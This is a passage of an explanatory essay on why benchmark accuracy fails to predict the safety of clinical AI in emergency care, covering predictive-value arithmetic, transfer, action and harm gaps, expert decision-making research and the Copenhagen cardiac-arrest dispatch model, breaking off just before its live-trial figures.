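# Why benchmark accuracy fails to predict AI safety in high-tempo clinical work

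## What accuracy scores measure and what safety requires

Clinical AI is software that estimates something about a patient, such as a diagnosis or the risk of getting worse, from information that staff have recorded. Developers mostly judge it by benchmark accuracy, which is how often its outputs match the reference answers for a fixed set of stored cases. Risk models are usually tested on old patient records with known outcomes, while large language models (programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of it) have often been tested on exam questions. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* describes a review in which only 5 percent of studies evaluating large language models for health care used real patient data.

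Hospitals also use this software in high-tempo clinical work, where people make decisions within seconds to hours, for several patients at once, while those patients' conditions change. Emergency departments and ambulance dispatch centres work like this. A system with a high score sometimes makes such work safer, but that doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the improvement from the score.

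A hypothetical 70-year-old man with back pain is waiting in the corridor of a busy emergency department. Software reads the notes of the triage nurse, who sorts arriving patients by urgency, and correctly flags him as a likely case of internal bleeding. For him to benefit, the alert has to reach someone while there is still time to act, and that person has to notice it among everything else on the screen. They have to trust it enough to go and look at him, but not so much that they stop considering other causes. They also have to be able to act on it, which may depend on a free scanner or an available surgeon. If the doctor who responds leaves a child with asthma who is getting tired, the alert may help the man but harm the child.

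In health informatics, most of this sequence is called the information value chain. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a systematic review, describes the chain for electronic records. Clinicians use the system, retrieve information, make a decision and act on it, such as by ordering a test or starting a drug. Only then can the outcome change. Each step depends on the one before, and any of them can fail.

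The child with asthma isn't in that chain, which is why safety needs a wide definition. From here on, safety means avoiding harm to patients across the whole unit, including those the tool was not assessing. Hardly anyone measures harm even to the patients a tool does assess. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. In 28 of those 34, the main endpoint was accuracy or some other stand-in for the patient's health, and only three trials measured outcomes such as death, major illness or the ability to function. Their search relied heavily on trial numbers in the regulator's own summaries, so it probably missed some trials, though it would have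 to have missed a great many to change the overall finding. Radiology devices made up 78 percent of the sample.

### What the scores count

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Most systems produce a number and issue an alert when it exceeds a threshold that someone has to choose. Raising the threshold tends to increase specificity but reduce sensitivity. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a prostate cancer test that divides the level of a blood marker by the size of the gland. With the threshold at 0.08, the test caught 98 percent of the significant cancers but cleared only 16 percent of the men without one. At 0.15, it caught 72 percent and cleared 57 percent.

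The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a system scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That makes it useful for comparing models, and papers often report it as their main result. But it depends only on the order in which the system ranks patients. If every risk estimate were halved, the AUROC would stay the same, but an alert set to fire above an estimated risk of 50 percent would never fire. A department has to pick one threshold and handle the alerts it produces.

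The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be true cases, is closer to what staff experience. It depends on both the model and the patients it is used on.

### One model, ten thousand patients

Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 97.4 percent, and runs on 10,000 emergency patients, 1 percent of whom have the condition. Of the 100 patients who have it, the system flags 85 and misses 15. Of the 9,900 who don't, it wrongly flags 2.6 percent, or about 257. That makes roughly 342 alerts, of which 85 are right: a positive predictive value of about 25 percent. Monaghan and colleagues give the general formula:

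Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Changing it and leaving the model alone gives the following, again for 10,000 patients.

| Prevalence | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 9 | about 260 | 3% |
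| 1% | 85 | about 257 | 25% |
| 5% | 425 | 247 | 63% |
| 20% | 1,700 | 208 | 89% |
| 50% | 4,250 | 130 | 97% |

The number of false alerts is nearly the same in the first three rows, but the number of true alerts changes. A developer who tests on equal numbers of cases and non-cases, as in the bottom row, could accurately report that 97 percent of alerts are correct. A nurse using the same model under the conditions in the second row would find that three out of four alerts are wrong.

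Plain accuracy is an even worse guide when a condition is rare. At 1 percent prevalence, the system classifies about 97.3 percent of patients correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would classify 99 percent correctly.

A predictive value of 25 percent could be acceptable or harmful, depending on what each false alert takes up. A department that sees 200 patients a day would take 50 days to see 10,000, so it would get about seven alerts a day, five of them false. If each false alert takes five minutes of a doctor's time, the total is under half an hour a day, which seems reasonable for catching 85 people with something dangerous over those 50 days. If each one ties up a resuscitation bay for half an hour, the department loses about two and a half hours a day of a space that other patients may need. Ten such tools running side by side would produce about 50 false alerts a day.

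The table also makes the questionable assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay constant as prevalence changes. Monaghan and colleagues treat them as stable for practical purposes. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) disagree in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, because tests go wrong mostly on borderline patients, whose share differs between populations. In their hypothetical example, a study compares hospital patients who clearly have an infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reports 97 percent for both measures. At a prevalence of 10 percent, that implies a positive predictive value of 78 percent. A study of the same test in the general population reports 72 percent sensitivity and 92 percent specificity, which lowers the predictive value to 50 percent at the same prevalence. However, a test that moves to a lower-risk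 population typically loses sensitivity but gains specificity, which would reduce the false alerts in the table's top rows. The table is therefore a first approximation, though its broad pattern still holds.

### Where a good score can stop short of safety

A model that scores well on stored cases may still be unsafe because it does worse on new patients, a problem referred to here as the transfer gap. This is the best understood reason that good scores fail to ensure safety, and the one statisticians have the most tools to address. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) show that a model's performance on its own development data can be misleadingly high. In their simulations with small samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, while the value from the full dataset was 0.815. The usual remedy is external validation, which tests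 the finished system on patients from a place or period not used to develop it. Collins and colleagues expect results to vary between hospitals and over time, and conclude that nobody can prove a model is always valid.

A stricter check is to run the system on live patients in silent mode, with its output hidden from staff. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a team that did this with a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted since development. After they addressed these shifts, the AUROC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data. The transfer gap can therefore be very large, but teams can find and close it before the model's advice affects any patient.

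Silent mode can also show how often alerts would fire, how long they take to appear and how much data is missing when the model needs it, but teams don't always check these things. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations, which overwhelmingly reported the AUROC and similar technical measures, with much less on how people would interact with the system. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a statement on the same review, notes that no formal guidelines for these trials exist. Even a very thorough silent trial can't show what staff would have done with the output, because they never see it.

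A model can also perform well without changing care, a problem called the action gap. Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026), in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, give a hypothetical example from intensive care. An alert predicts that a patient recovering from septic shock will need a breathing tube within 48 hours, but the patient seems well when a clinician checks. Staff already check vital signs every hour, and there's no clinical reason to step up breathing support yet. Even if the prediction is almost certainly right, staff can't do anything useful with it. The paper also describes the opposite problem, in which an alert flags a badly placed breathing tube on a routine chest X-ray, an error clinicians usually spot within minutes by themselves. Naturalistic decision making is the study of how experienced people make such judgements in real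 settings, under time pressure and uncertainty.

Some arithmetic shows how much the action gap can matter. Suppose each of the 85 correct alerts helps the patient only if four things happen: the alert arrives in time, somebody notices it, they believe it and they are able to act. If each step works nine times out of ten, about 56 of the 85 patients get any benefit. Raising the model's sensitivity from 85 to 95 percent would bring that to about 62, while getting each step to work 19 times out of 20 with the same model would bring it to about 69. The numbers are invented, and the steps aren't really independent of the model, since staff who have just dealt with three false alerts will be slower to believe the next one. Still, a team could spend a year improving the model when improving the four steps would help more patients.

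Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model whose risk estimates match patient outcomes both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 30 percent risk of cardiac arrest for a group of patients. If staff respond and the response works, fewer than 30 percent arrest, and the estimate now looks too high. If the estimate still matches the arrest rate after deployment, outcomes haven't changed.

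The remaining possibility, the harm gap, is that people change what they do and patients are worse off as a result. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on assessing medical AI, lists some of the ways this can happen. One is alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts after many false or unhelpful ones. Another is automation bias, which can lead to over-reliance, where a person follows a system's output when it is wrong and they would have done better alone. The extra workload can also do harm by itself, as with the child with asthma.

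Even a correct prediction can do harm, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show with a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it reserves treatment for those with the longest expected survival. A model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and faster growth does mean a shorter life. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUROC rises.

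The proof assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one and that the model adds a single yes-or-no feature. These assumptions are probably too simple to predict what will happen in any particular emergency department, but the warning about monitoring still applies. Most emergency alerts aim to get treatment to high-risk patients. In the simple version of that setting, where nobody got the treatment before and it helps everyone who gets it, the AUROC falls after deployment because the highest-scoring patients stop having the bad outcome. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might then switch off a tool that was saving lives.

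Researchers disagree about how much benchmarks can show. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) treats them as necessary but insufficient, and attributes their shortcomings more to unstated assumptions about how people will use the model than to poor test design. Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on clinical AI benchmarks, would use them only to select candidate models, and would rely on prospective studies to justify deployment. They add that some models with modest scores have brought real clinical benefit. If that's right, a top score isn't strictly necessary either, although a model that ranks patients no better than chance gives clinicians no useful information from its ranking. To see how far accuracy contributes to safety, we can examine systems that people have used, or tested in conditions close to use, and sort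 them by whether they show a gap in transfer, action or harm. A single system can show more than one gap, and where a deployment helped, we need to explain how its staff kept all three small.

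## How emergency clinicians decide and what interrupts them

An alert in an emergency department usually reaches a clinician who already has a theory about the patient and is in the middle of a task for someone else. Its effect depends on how the clinician formed that theory and how much attention they can spare. Since the 1980s, researchers in naturalistic decision making have interviewed experts about how they made difficult decisions in the field. Other researchers have followed emergency staff in hospitals, recording what they do and who interrupts them.

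### What fire commanders told Klein

Much of this research goes back to studies of firefighters. Gary Klein, an American psychologist, wanted to know how people decide with lives at stake and almost no time. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) recounts Klein's first interview with a fire chief, who warned that it would be short because he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol.

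In textbook theories of the time, a decision-maker listed the options, scored each on several dimensions and picked the one with the highest total. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, tested these theories against 32 real incidents, nearly all fires. They interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years in firefighting. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and, for every point at which the officer could have acted differently, asked what he knew, what the alternatives were and why he chose as he did.

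The commanders compared two or more options at fewer than 12 percent of the 156 decision points. At 127 of the points, they recognised the situation as typical and knew from that what to do. They made about 78 percent of the decisions in under a minute.

The chief was right that commanders rarely felt they were choosing anything, but wrong about the protocol. Klein and colleagues looked for decisions that followed a rule simple enough for a complete novice to apply safely, and found none. Even a rule like "get out if the roof is about to collapse" only works for people who can tell when a roof is about to collapse.

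The study has weaknesses. It relied on memory, and four of the incidents were more than five years old. The commanders usually couldn't think of any alternatives, so the interviewers asked what a novice might have tried, and sometimes had to suggest the options themselves. Nobody formally measured whether two researchers would classify the same decision in the same way. The study was also designed to describe how commanders decide, not to test whether they were right. *Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 2008) reports some evidence on decision quality from a separate experiment, in which the first moves that occurred to chess players were much better than chance.

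### The recognition-primed decision, step by step

Klein's explanation of these findings is the recognition-primed decision model. An expert recognises a situation as familiar, imagines the first workable action playing out, and then acts or adjusts. Recognition supplies four things more or less at once:

- the cues that matter in this kind of situation
- expectancies, meaning what ought to happen next if the expert has read it correctly
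- goals that are realistic
- the action people typically take

Before acting, the expert imagines how the action would play out, which Klein calls mental simulation. If it would work, they do it. If it would nearly work, they change it, and if it can't be fixed, they consider the next most typical action. They take the first option that is good enough rather than searching for the best one. If the situation is unfamiliar, or something contradicts what they expected, they look for more information and reassess what they are dealing with.

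In a hypothetical emergency case, a 58-year-old man comes in with chest pain, grey and sweating. The doctor has seen hundreds of patients like him and thinks of a heart attack before he has finished his first sentence. The cues are his age, his colour, the sweat and the location of the pain. She expects to hear that the pain built up over several minutes and to see changes on the ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Her goal is to restore blood flow to the heart muscle, and the typical action is to give drugs that stop blood from clotting and call a cardiologist.

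She asks how it started. He says he was reaching for a jar, and the pain was worst in the first second, then went through to his back. His ECG looks almost normal. A heart attack could cause any one of these, but it doesn't explain them well together. So she imagines giving the usual treatment if he instead has a tear in the wall of the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. In that case, the drugs could make him bleed to death. She holds them back, feels the pulse in both arms, finds the left one weaker and sends him for a scan.

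A model given only the triage note (58, male, chest pain, sweating) might well rank a heart attack first, a sensible guess for most patients with that note. The weak pulse is in the record only because the story bothered the doctor enough that she checked for it. If someone later uses the archived case to test a diagnostic model, the record will already include the jar, the pulse and the scan request. The doctor half suspected the answer when she picked out these useful facts, so a model that identifies the torn aorta from them has done only the last part of her job.

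Klein and colleagues describe a real mismatch of this kind. An officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the heart of the fire, at the back. The water didn't have the expected effect, and the house was getting very hot and oddly quiet. He didn't understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. The researchers' explanation is that he noticed a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together. Only three of the 156 decision points involved a mismatch like this, though they may matter more than you would expect from so few cases.

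### How emergency clinicians reach a diagnosis

Doctors seem to work in a similar way, although the evidence is thinner. ShadowBox Training's *Guarding Against Fixation, Leaning on Stories* summarises its team's interviews with 43 practitioners who had worked in three emergency departments. The practitioners often had a working diagnosis within moments of seeing the patient. In 63.3 percent of cases, they made sense of the symptoms through a story about their cause and likely course. They listed possible diagnoses and ruled them in or out in only 30 percent of cases.

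Irvine, Van Der Meer and Megiddo (2025), in *Expert decision-making in clinicians*, studied 67 decisions in a British acute medical unit, which takes urgent patients from the community and the emergency department. Doctors there answered referral calls and decided where each patient should go. Irvine, a senior doctor, recorded six of her own decisions, watched five other senior doctors and three trainees, and interviewed them for a few minutes after each call. Senior doctors usually thought of a single solution, then checked it consciously, partly by noticing whether it felt right. Senior doctors and trainees both relied mostly on standard solutions to familiar problems, but only the senior doctors came up with new ones.

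Irvine and colleagues cite experiments in which experts and non-experts alike formed hypotheses early, often before they had all the data. Accuracy, rather than speed, set the experts apart. An AI system's suggestion based on test results will therefore normally arrive after the clinician has formed a hypothesis, so it has to persuade the clinician to reconsider, not just supply information.

Some of the cues experts use never reach a record, or reach it late. The practitioners in the interviews mentioned skin colour, breathing sounds and how a patient moved. McCormack, Wiggins and colleagues (2014), in *Expert and competent non-expert visual cues during simulated diagnosis in intensive care*, tracked the eyes of six expert intensive care doctors and 12 competent but less expert ones during their first 90 seconds with a manikin of a baby struggling to breathe. The less expert doctors spent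 more time looking at the nurse, while the experts spent relatively more on the baby's head and face. This is only suggestive, because the study involved just 18 doctors and a manikin. Still, a model that works from a nurse's typed note depends entirely on what the nurse noticed.

Patients, families and the rest of the team also help emergency physicians decide. Manojlovich, Cassady and colleagues (2025), in *Using Video Ethnography and Stimulated Recall Interviews to Describe the Diagnostic Process*, fitted 11 emergency physicians with head-mounted cameras, recorded about 24 hours of work, then played them clips and asked what they had been thinking. The physicians said they crouched to a patient's eye level because people who trusted them told them more. Families brought phone videos of symptoms, which often showed the problem more clearly than a description could. The researchers excluded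 patients who needed immediate treatment, so the footage doesn't include the fastest decisions.

A clinician who settles on a story early risks fixation, which means holding on to the first explanation after it has stopped fitting. ShadowBox Training gives the example of staff who miss a heart problem because a relative tells them "it's always a UTI" (a urinary infection). The experienced practitioners worried about fixation because they had made this mistake before, and they had developed ways to guard against it. Many wanted to see the raw data before hearing anyone else's interpretation, and one never wanted to be told that an ECG was normal. Some treated their own unease as a reason to look again. In the video study, some physicians wrote out every diagnosis they were considering so that colleagues could see what had worried them.

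An AI system's output is a second-hand interpretation of the data, so a careful doctor has a decent reason to look at it last. This could help the patient by preserving the doctor's independent opinion, or it could mean that the doctor sees the output too late for it to matter.

These interviews don't show that quick stories are reliable, because the interviewers deliberately collected successful diagnoses. A doctor who had got a diagnosis badly wrong might have described the same process.

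### When staff respond to alerts

If clinicians form a theory within moments, the timing of advice should matter. *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making* (Born, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 83 studies that compared emergency care with and without an information system. It sorted the systems by whether the information came before or after the clinician had a working diagnosis, and by whether it appeared on its own, as an alert, or only when someone looked it up. The table gives the share of outcome measures that improved as intended.

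| | Alerts | Tools that staff consult |
|---|---|---|
| Before a working diagnosis | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| After a working diagnosis | 35 of 40 (87%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Another group of tools, which gave staff a patient's medical history or made records easier to read, supported both stages and improved 22 of 25 measures.

Born and colleagues explain the pattern by information overload. Early on, clinicians already have more information than they can comfortably handle, and an alert adds to it. They are also likely to be at the bedside, away from the computer showing the alert, and some alerts appeared after staff had given the treatment. Three of the early alerts that did work involved only one action, such as taking a blood culture. Later, the work is calmer. A warning that guidelines advise against a scan, shown as the doctor orders it, concerns a decision the doctor is making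 at that moment and can easily reverse. Looking things up follows the opposite pattern, because people do it when they feel unsure, and they usually feel sure by this stage.

The account is persuasive, but the table probably exaggerates the effect of timing. Nine of the 20 early measures for alerts were deaths, length of stay or hospital admissions, and the alerts improved none of them. The other 11 counted what staff did and how fast, and the alerts improved six. Of the 40 later measures, 32 came from alerts about scans and drug orders. Success there mostly meant that a doctor ordered something different or wrote a better note, which is much easier to achieve than a change in the death rate. The early alerts were also harder to get right, because spotting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from partial records produces far more false alarms than checking an order against a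 rule. Born and colleagues didn't take the systems' accuracy into account, and they gave weak and strong studies equal weight. Only 14 measures covered tools that staff consult at one particular stage, and such tools work only if people open them, which they may do less as a shift wears on.

Even so, these results look a lot like the action gap. Clinicians responded to the early alert some of the time, and six of 11 measures of staff behaviour improved, but none of the nine downstream measures did.

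### Who interrupts, and how often

For *Emergency department workplace interruptions* (Chisholm, Collison and colleagues, 2000), one observer followed emergency physicians for three hours at a time at an urban teaching hospital, a suburban teaching hospital and a rural community hospital. In three hours, the average physician saw 12 patients and carried out about 68 tasks, or roughly one every two minutes and 40 seconds. The average physician also had 31 interruptions, which briefly took their attention but didn't make them switch tasks, and 21 breaks in task, which lasted more than ten seconds and left them doing something else. Both became more common as physicians looked after more patients at once (correlations of 0.63 for interruptions and 0.56 for breaks in task).

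Most interruptions come from colleagues. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *New study offers tips for physicians to better manage interruptions* (2017) describes observations of 18 emergency physicians, in which staff speaking to them in person made up 87 percent of interruptions and phone calls 9 percent. A residual category that included devices and pages made up 2.5 percent. The physicians were most often at a computer when interrupted. In research summarised by JournalFeed's *Our Job IS Interruptions*, emergency physicians immediately stopped what they were doing in 75 percent of cases, and delayed or refused the interruption in only 2 percent. A new AI alert would therefore add to the many interruptions from colleagues, and would appear on the screen where physicians are already interrupted most often.

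In another observational study, emergency doctors failed to return to 18.5 percent of interrupted tasks. After the researchers accounted for longer tasks attracting more interruptions, they found that the doctors finished interrupted tasks faster than uninterrupted ones. The doctors may have cut the interrupted tasks short to catch up.

Whether patients come to harm is much less clear. Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, reviewed 19 studies and found only one that directly measured errors. In that study, observers shadowed 36 physicians for 120 hours on day shifts at a teaching hospital in Sydney. They recorded every task, interruption and period of multitasking, and afterwards asked the physicians how much they had slept. A pharmacist who hadn't seen these observations then checked 239 medication orders that 28 of the physicians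 had written, and found 208 errors. Of these, 27 were clinical, such as a drug that was wrong for the patient's condition, and 181 were procedural, such as a missing unit.

The rate of clinical errors was 2.8 times as high when physicians were interrupted while prescribing (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 6.5). Interruptions made no clear difference to procedural errors, but these were 1.9 times as frequent when physicians multitasked. Physicians who had slept less than usual in the previous 24 hours made clinical errors at 16 times the rate of those who had slept their normal amount. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else, seemed to protect against both kinds of error, with each extra ten points on a 75-point test associated with about 19 percent fewer errors.

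The sixteenfold figure is a rough estimate. Its confidence interval runs from 5 to 56, only 11 of the 56 sessions with sleep data followed a short night, and every estimate of this kind is based on 27 clinical errors. The pharmacists also rated 94 percent of all the errors as minor or insignificant. The study didn't assign interruptions at random, so difficult moments might have caused both the interruptions and the errors, though the analysis found no link between clinical errors and how busy the department was. Fatigue and interruptions very plausibly make prescribing worse, but the study can't show by how much.

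By contrast, experiments on diagnosis suggest that interruptions do little harm. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments, none of which showed an effect. In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, emergency physicians listened to a medical student describe a patient and had to break off to check an ECG for signs of a heart attack. Switching tasks didn't affect how accurately they read the ECG. These results may be consistent with the Sydney study if a short interruption does little damage to a single diagnosis, and the harm comes from half-written orders and tasks that nobody goes back to. A benchmark would miss that harm, as would any experiment that scores one answer at a time.

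Some interruptions are also what the patient needs. The ECG in that simulation represents a common event, in which someone hands a busy doctor a tracing that shows a person in the waiting room is having a heart attack. Klanjšek and colleagues found reports of interruptions that passed on urgent information, moved staff to a higher-priority patient or aimed to prevent a mistake. Most of this evidence is observation or clinicians' own accounts, and none of it shows better outcomes for patients, but it does rule out treating every interruption as harmful. An alert about internal bleeding justifies disturbing a doctor who is writing up notes, but perhaps not one who is working out a child's drug dose. To tell these situations apart, a system would need information about what the doctor is doing, as well as how ill the patient is.

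### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, the job as procedures describe it and as managers and software designers picture it, from work as done, which is what people actually do. The two never match completely, and often they shouldn't. Klanjšek and colleagues draw on the safety theorist Erik Hollnagel, who argues that safety depends on how staff adapt to changing conditions as well as on preventing failures.

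In principle, a doctor examines a patient, thinks of possible diagnoses and orders the tests that would distinguish between them. Manojlovich and colleagues found that this changed when the emergency department filled up. Physicians knew that patients with milder problems would wait a long time, so they ordered many tests for them at once, which they called a "shotgun" approach, to get the results sooner. Under the rule of "worst is first", they still made sure to test for anything life-threatening. Staff put the milder cases on stretchers in the corridor, where some got sicker, and moving them to a cubicle with proper supplies took time and people. For some urgent blood tests, a paper printout reached the doctor before the electronic result did.

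Each of these adaptations could mislead a model. Suppose a developer treats an order for a heart-damage blood test as a sign that the doctor suspects a heart attack. That is probably right on a quiet morning, but on a packed evening the order may only mean that the waiting room is full. The model's risk estimates would then rise with the queue although the patients were no sicker. Similarly, a model that waits for the electronic result could alert a doctor who read the printout ten minutes ago and has already acted. A developer who looks only for differences between patients could miss both problems, because neither involves a change in the disease.

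Clinicians' goals also change as they work. The policy in the British unit was for senior doctors to pick out patients who could safely avoid a hospital bed. But the hospital was regularly more than 90 percent full, and Irvine and colleagues saw the doctors shift from moment to moment between getting the best care for the patient on the phone, keeping the whole system moving, and being fair to everyone else who was waiting. Two doctors could have good reasons for sending the same patient to different places, and a benchmark with one reference answer per patient would mark at least one of them wrong.

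### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, worked with Klein for several years to find out where they disagreed, and they found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that an intuitive judgement deserves trust only if the environment contains reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Feeling confident in an intuition is not a reason to trust it, because people feel just as sure of intuitions without that basis.

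A good medical example of skilled intuition comes from a neonatal intensive care unit, where nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Researchers took them through particular cases and identified the cues they were using. Some weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The cues did indicate infection, and the nurses had seen enough sick babies to learn them.

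Kahneman and Klein also describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was causing the illness he predicted. His feedback was quick and clear but completely misleading.

Kahneman and Klein regard medicine as a fairly predictable environment overall, but nurses and physicians show real expertise in some tasks and not in others. Emergency work includes both kinds of task. A doctor who gives a drug for low blood pressure sees within minutes whether it worked, but one who sends a patient home with a headache may never hear that the patient had a bleed in the brain and went to a different hospital two days later. To the doctor, that discharge looks the same as a correct one. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar problem among financial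 professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get good feedback on short-term judgements and grow overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. The same thing probably happens with decisions to discharge.

Anchoring bias, in which an early number or suggestion pulls later judgements towards it, adds to the worry. When researchers first ask people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, those people go on to give much higher estimates than people asked about $30,000, and they deny that the question influenced them. The ambulance crew's first guess, the triage label or an AI system's suggestion could easily affect a diagnosis in the same way. Irvine and colleagues object that studies of such mental shortcuts in medicine have concentrated on the harm they do and have included few real experts. That's a fair criticism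 of those studies' estimates, but it doesn't show that experts are immune.

Direct evidence also supports using algorithms. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared clinicians with statistical or mechanical methods. The algorithms did better in 63 studies, the clinicians in eight, and there was no real difference in the other 65. Much of the algorithms' advantage comes from applying the same reasoning every time. In one experiment, a researcher asked 29 clinicians to classify patients from personality tests and built an equation to imitate each clinician. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

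Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to clearly outperform people in two kinds of situation, both of which occur in emergency departments. In the first, the cues are weak and people can't identify them or weigh them consistently, as when a doctor tries to guess which of 50 discharged patients will return within a week. In the second, the cues are so strong that only a lapse of attention could lead to a mistake, as when nobody has opened a test result showing a dangerously high potassium level. The studies of interruptions suggest that such lapses are common. Software doesn't get tired, and a hospital could also give it the outcomes that the discharging doctor never hears about.

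The same paper lists the conditions an algorithm needs, which are the right variables, a reliably measured outcome, plenty of similar cases, and circumstances that won't change enough to make it obsolete. Emergency departments often lack the right variables, because nobody records how a patient looked, and they often lack stability, because the way staff actually work changes with the size of the queue. Kahneman and Klein also want people to keep supervising the algorithm, but warn that people become more passive and less watchful when an algorithm makes the decisions. Their argument implies that AI should help most with weak statistical signals and forgotten results, and least where an experienced nurse can see at a glance that something is wrong.

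### What a stored case leaves out

A stored case removes much of what makes this work hard, and some of what makes it possible:

- The patient's condition stays the same while the model works, so a late answer scores as well as an early one.
- Someone has already chosen which facts to collect, often because they suspected the diagnosis.
- Nobody can look at the patient, listen to them breathe or ask how the pain started.
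- There is only one patient, so time spent on this one costs the others nothing.
- Nobody interrupts, and no task gets dropped halfway through.
- No tired person has to notice the answer, believe it and act on it.
- Nobody has to hand the patient over to another team, a step at which field studies of handoffs have found that information goes missing.

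## Cardiac arrest alerts for emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen

Ambulance dispatchers have less information than a doctor at the bedside because they can't see the patient. If the patient's heart has stopped, they can't speak to the patient either, and a relative or passer-by makes the call. A dispatcher who recognises the cardiac arrest can talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), pressing hard on the patient's chest to keep some blood moving until an ambulance arrives. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, estimate that each minute without CPR lowers the chance of survival by about 10 percent.

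Gasping is a major reason cardiac arrests are hard to recognise over the phone. In *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2024), Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues reviewed 62 studies and found that 30 to 60 percent of patients gasp after their heart stops. Callers describe this as snoring or weak breathing, and both they and dispatchers often mistake it for normal breathing. Copenhagen's dispatchers, who are all nurses or paramedics, used to miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests. They also get little practice, since arrests make up around 1 percent of emergency calls and each of the roughly 65 dispatchers handles only 10 to 20 a year.

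### A model that beat dispatchers on recorded calls

The city's emergency medical service set out to improve this with a start-up called Corti, which a document from Region Hovedstaden, the regional authority, names as its partner. One part of Corti's system transcribes the call, and another uses the text to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest. The estimate rises if the caller says the patient is unconscious, and it may pass the threshold for an alert if they then mention blue lips. An earlier version also used background sounds, but passing buses and scraping chairs sounded too much like gasping, so the team restricted the model to words.

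Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, tested the model on 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The model had a sensitivity of 84.1 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for the dispatchers who had taken the calls. It was also faster, with a median of 44 seconds compared with 54, but its specificity was slightly lower, at 97.3 percent compared with 98.8. These were good results, though the sensitivity was below the 95 percent detection rate given in the World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018).

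The model also relied partly on the dispatcher it was compared with. Its input text included the dispatcher's questions as well as the caller's answers, so it benefited from whatever the dispatcher had thought to ask. Zicari and colleagues point out that a dispatcher's questions can make the model more likely to classify a call as a cardiac arrest.

### The same accuracy on live calls

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in which the team ran the same model on live calls from September 2018 to the end of 2019. Every second, the model recalculated the probability of an arrest from everything said so far. When the probability passed a preset threshold, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert on their main screen or the system only logged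 it. The same dispatchers took calls in both groups. If no alert appeared, they couldn't tell whether the model had found nothing, the trial had suppressed an alert or the system was down.

The lead investigator had introduced the system at four staff meetings, each with an hour of training, and dispatchers saw every alert for a month before the trial. After an alert, they were supposed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. If they agreed it was an arrest, they sent an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle and had the caller start CPR. They could also ignore the alert.

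The model's performance barely changed from the recordings to live calls four years later, as these figures from the two studies show.

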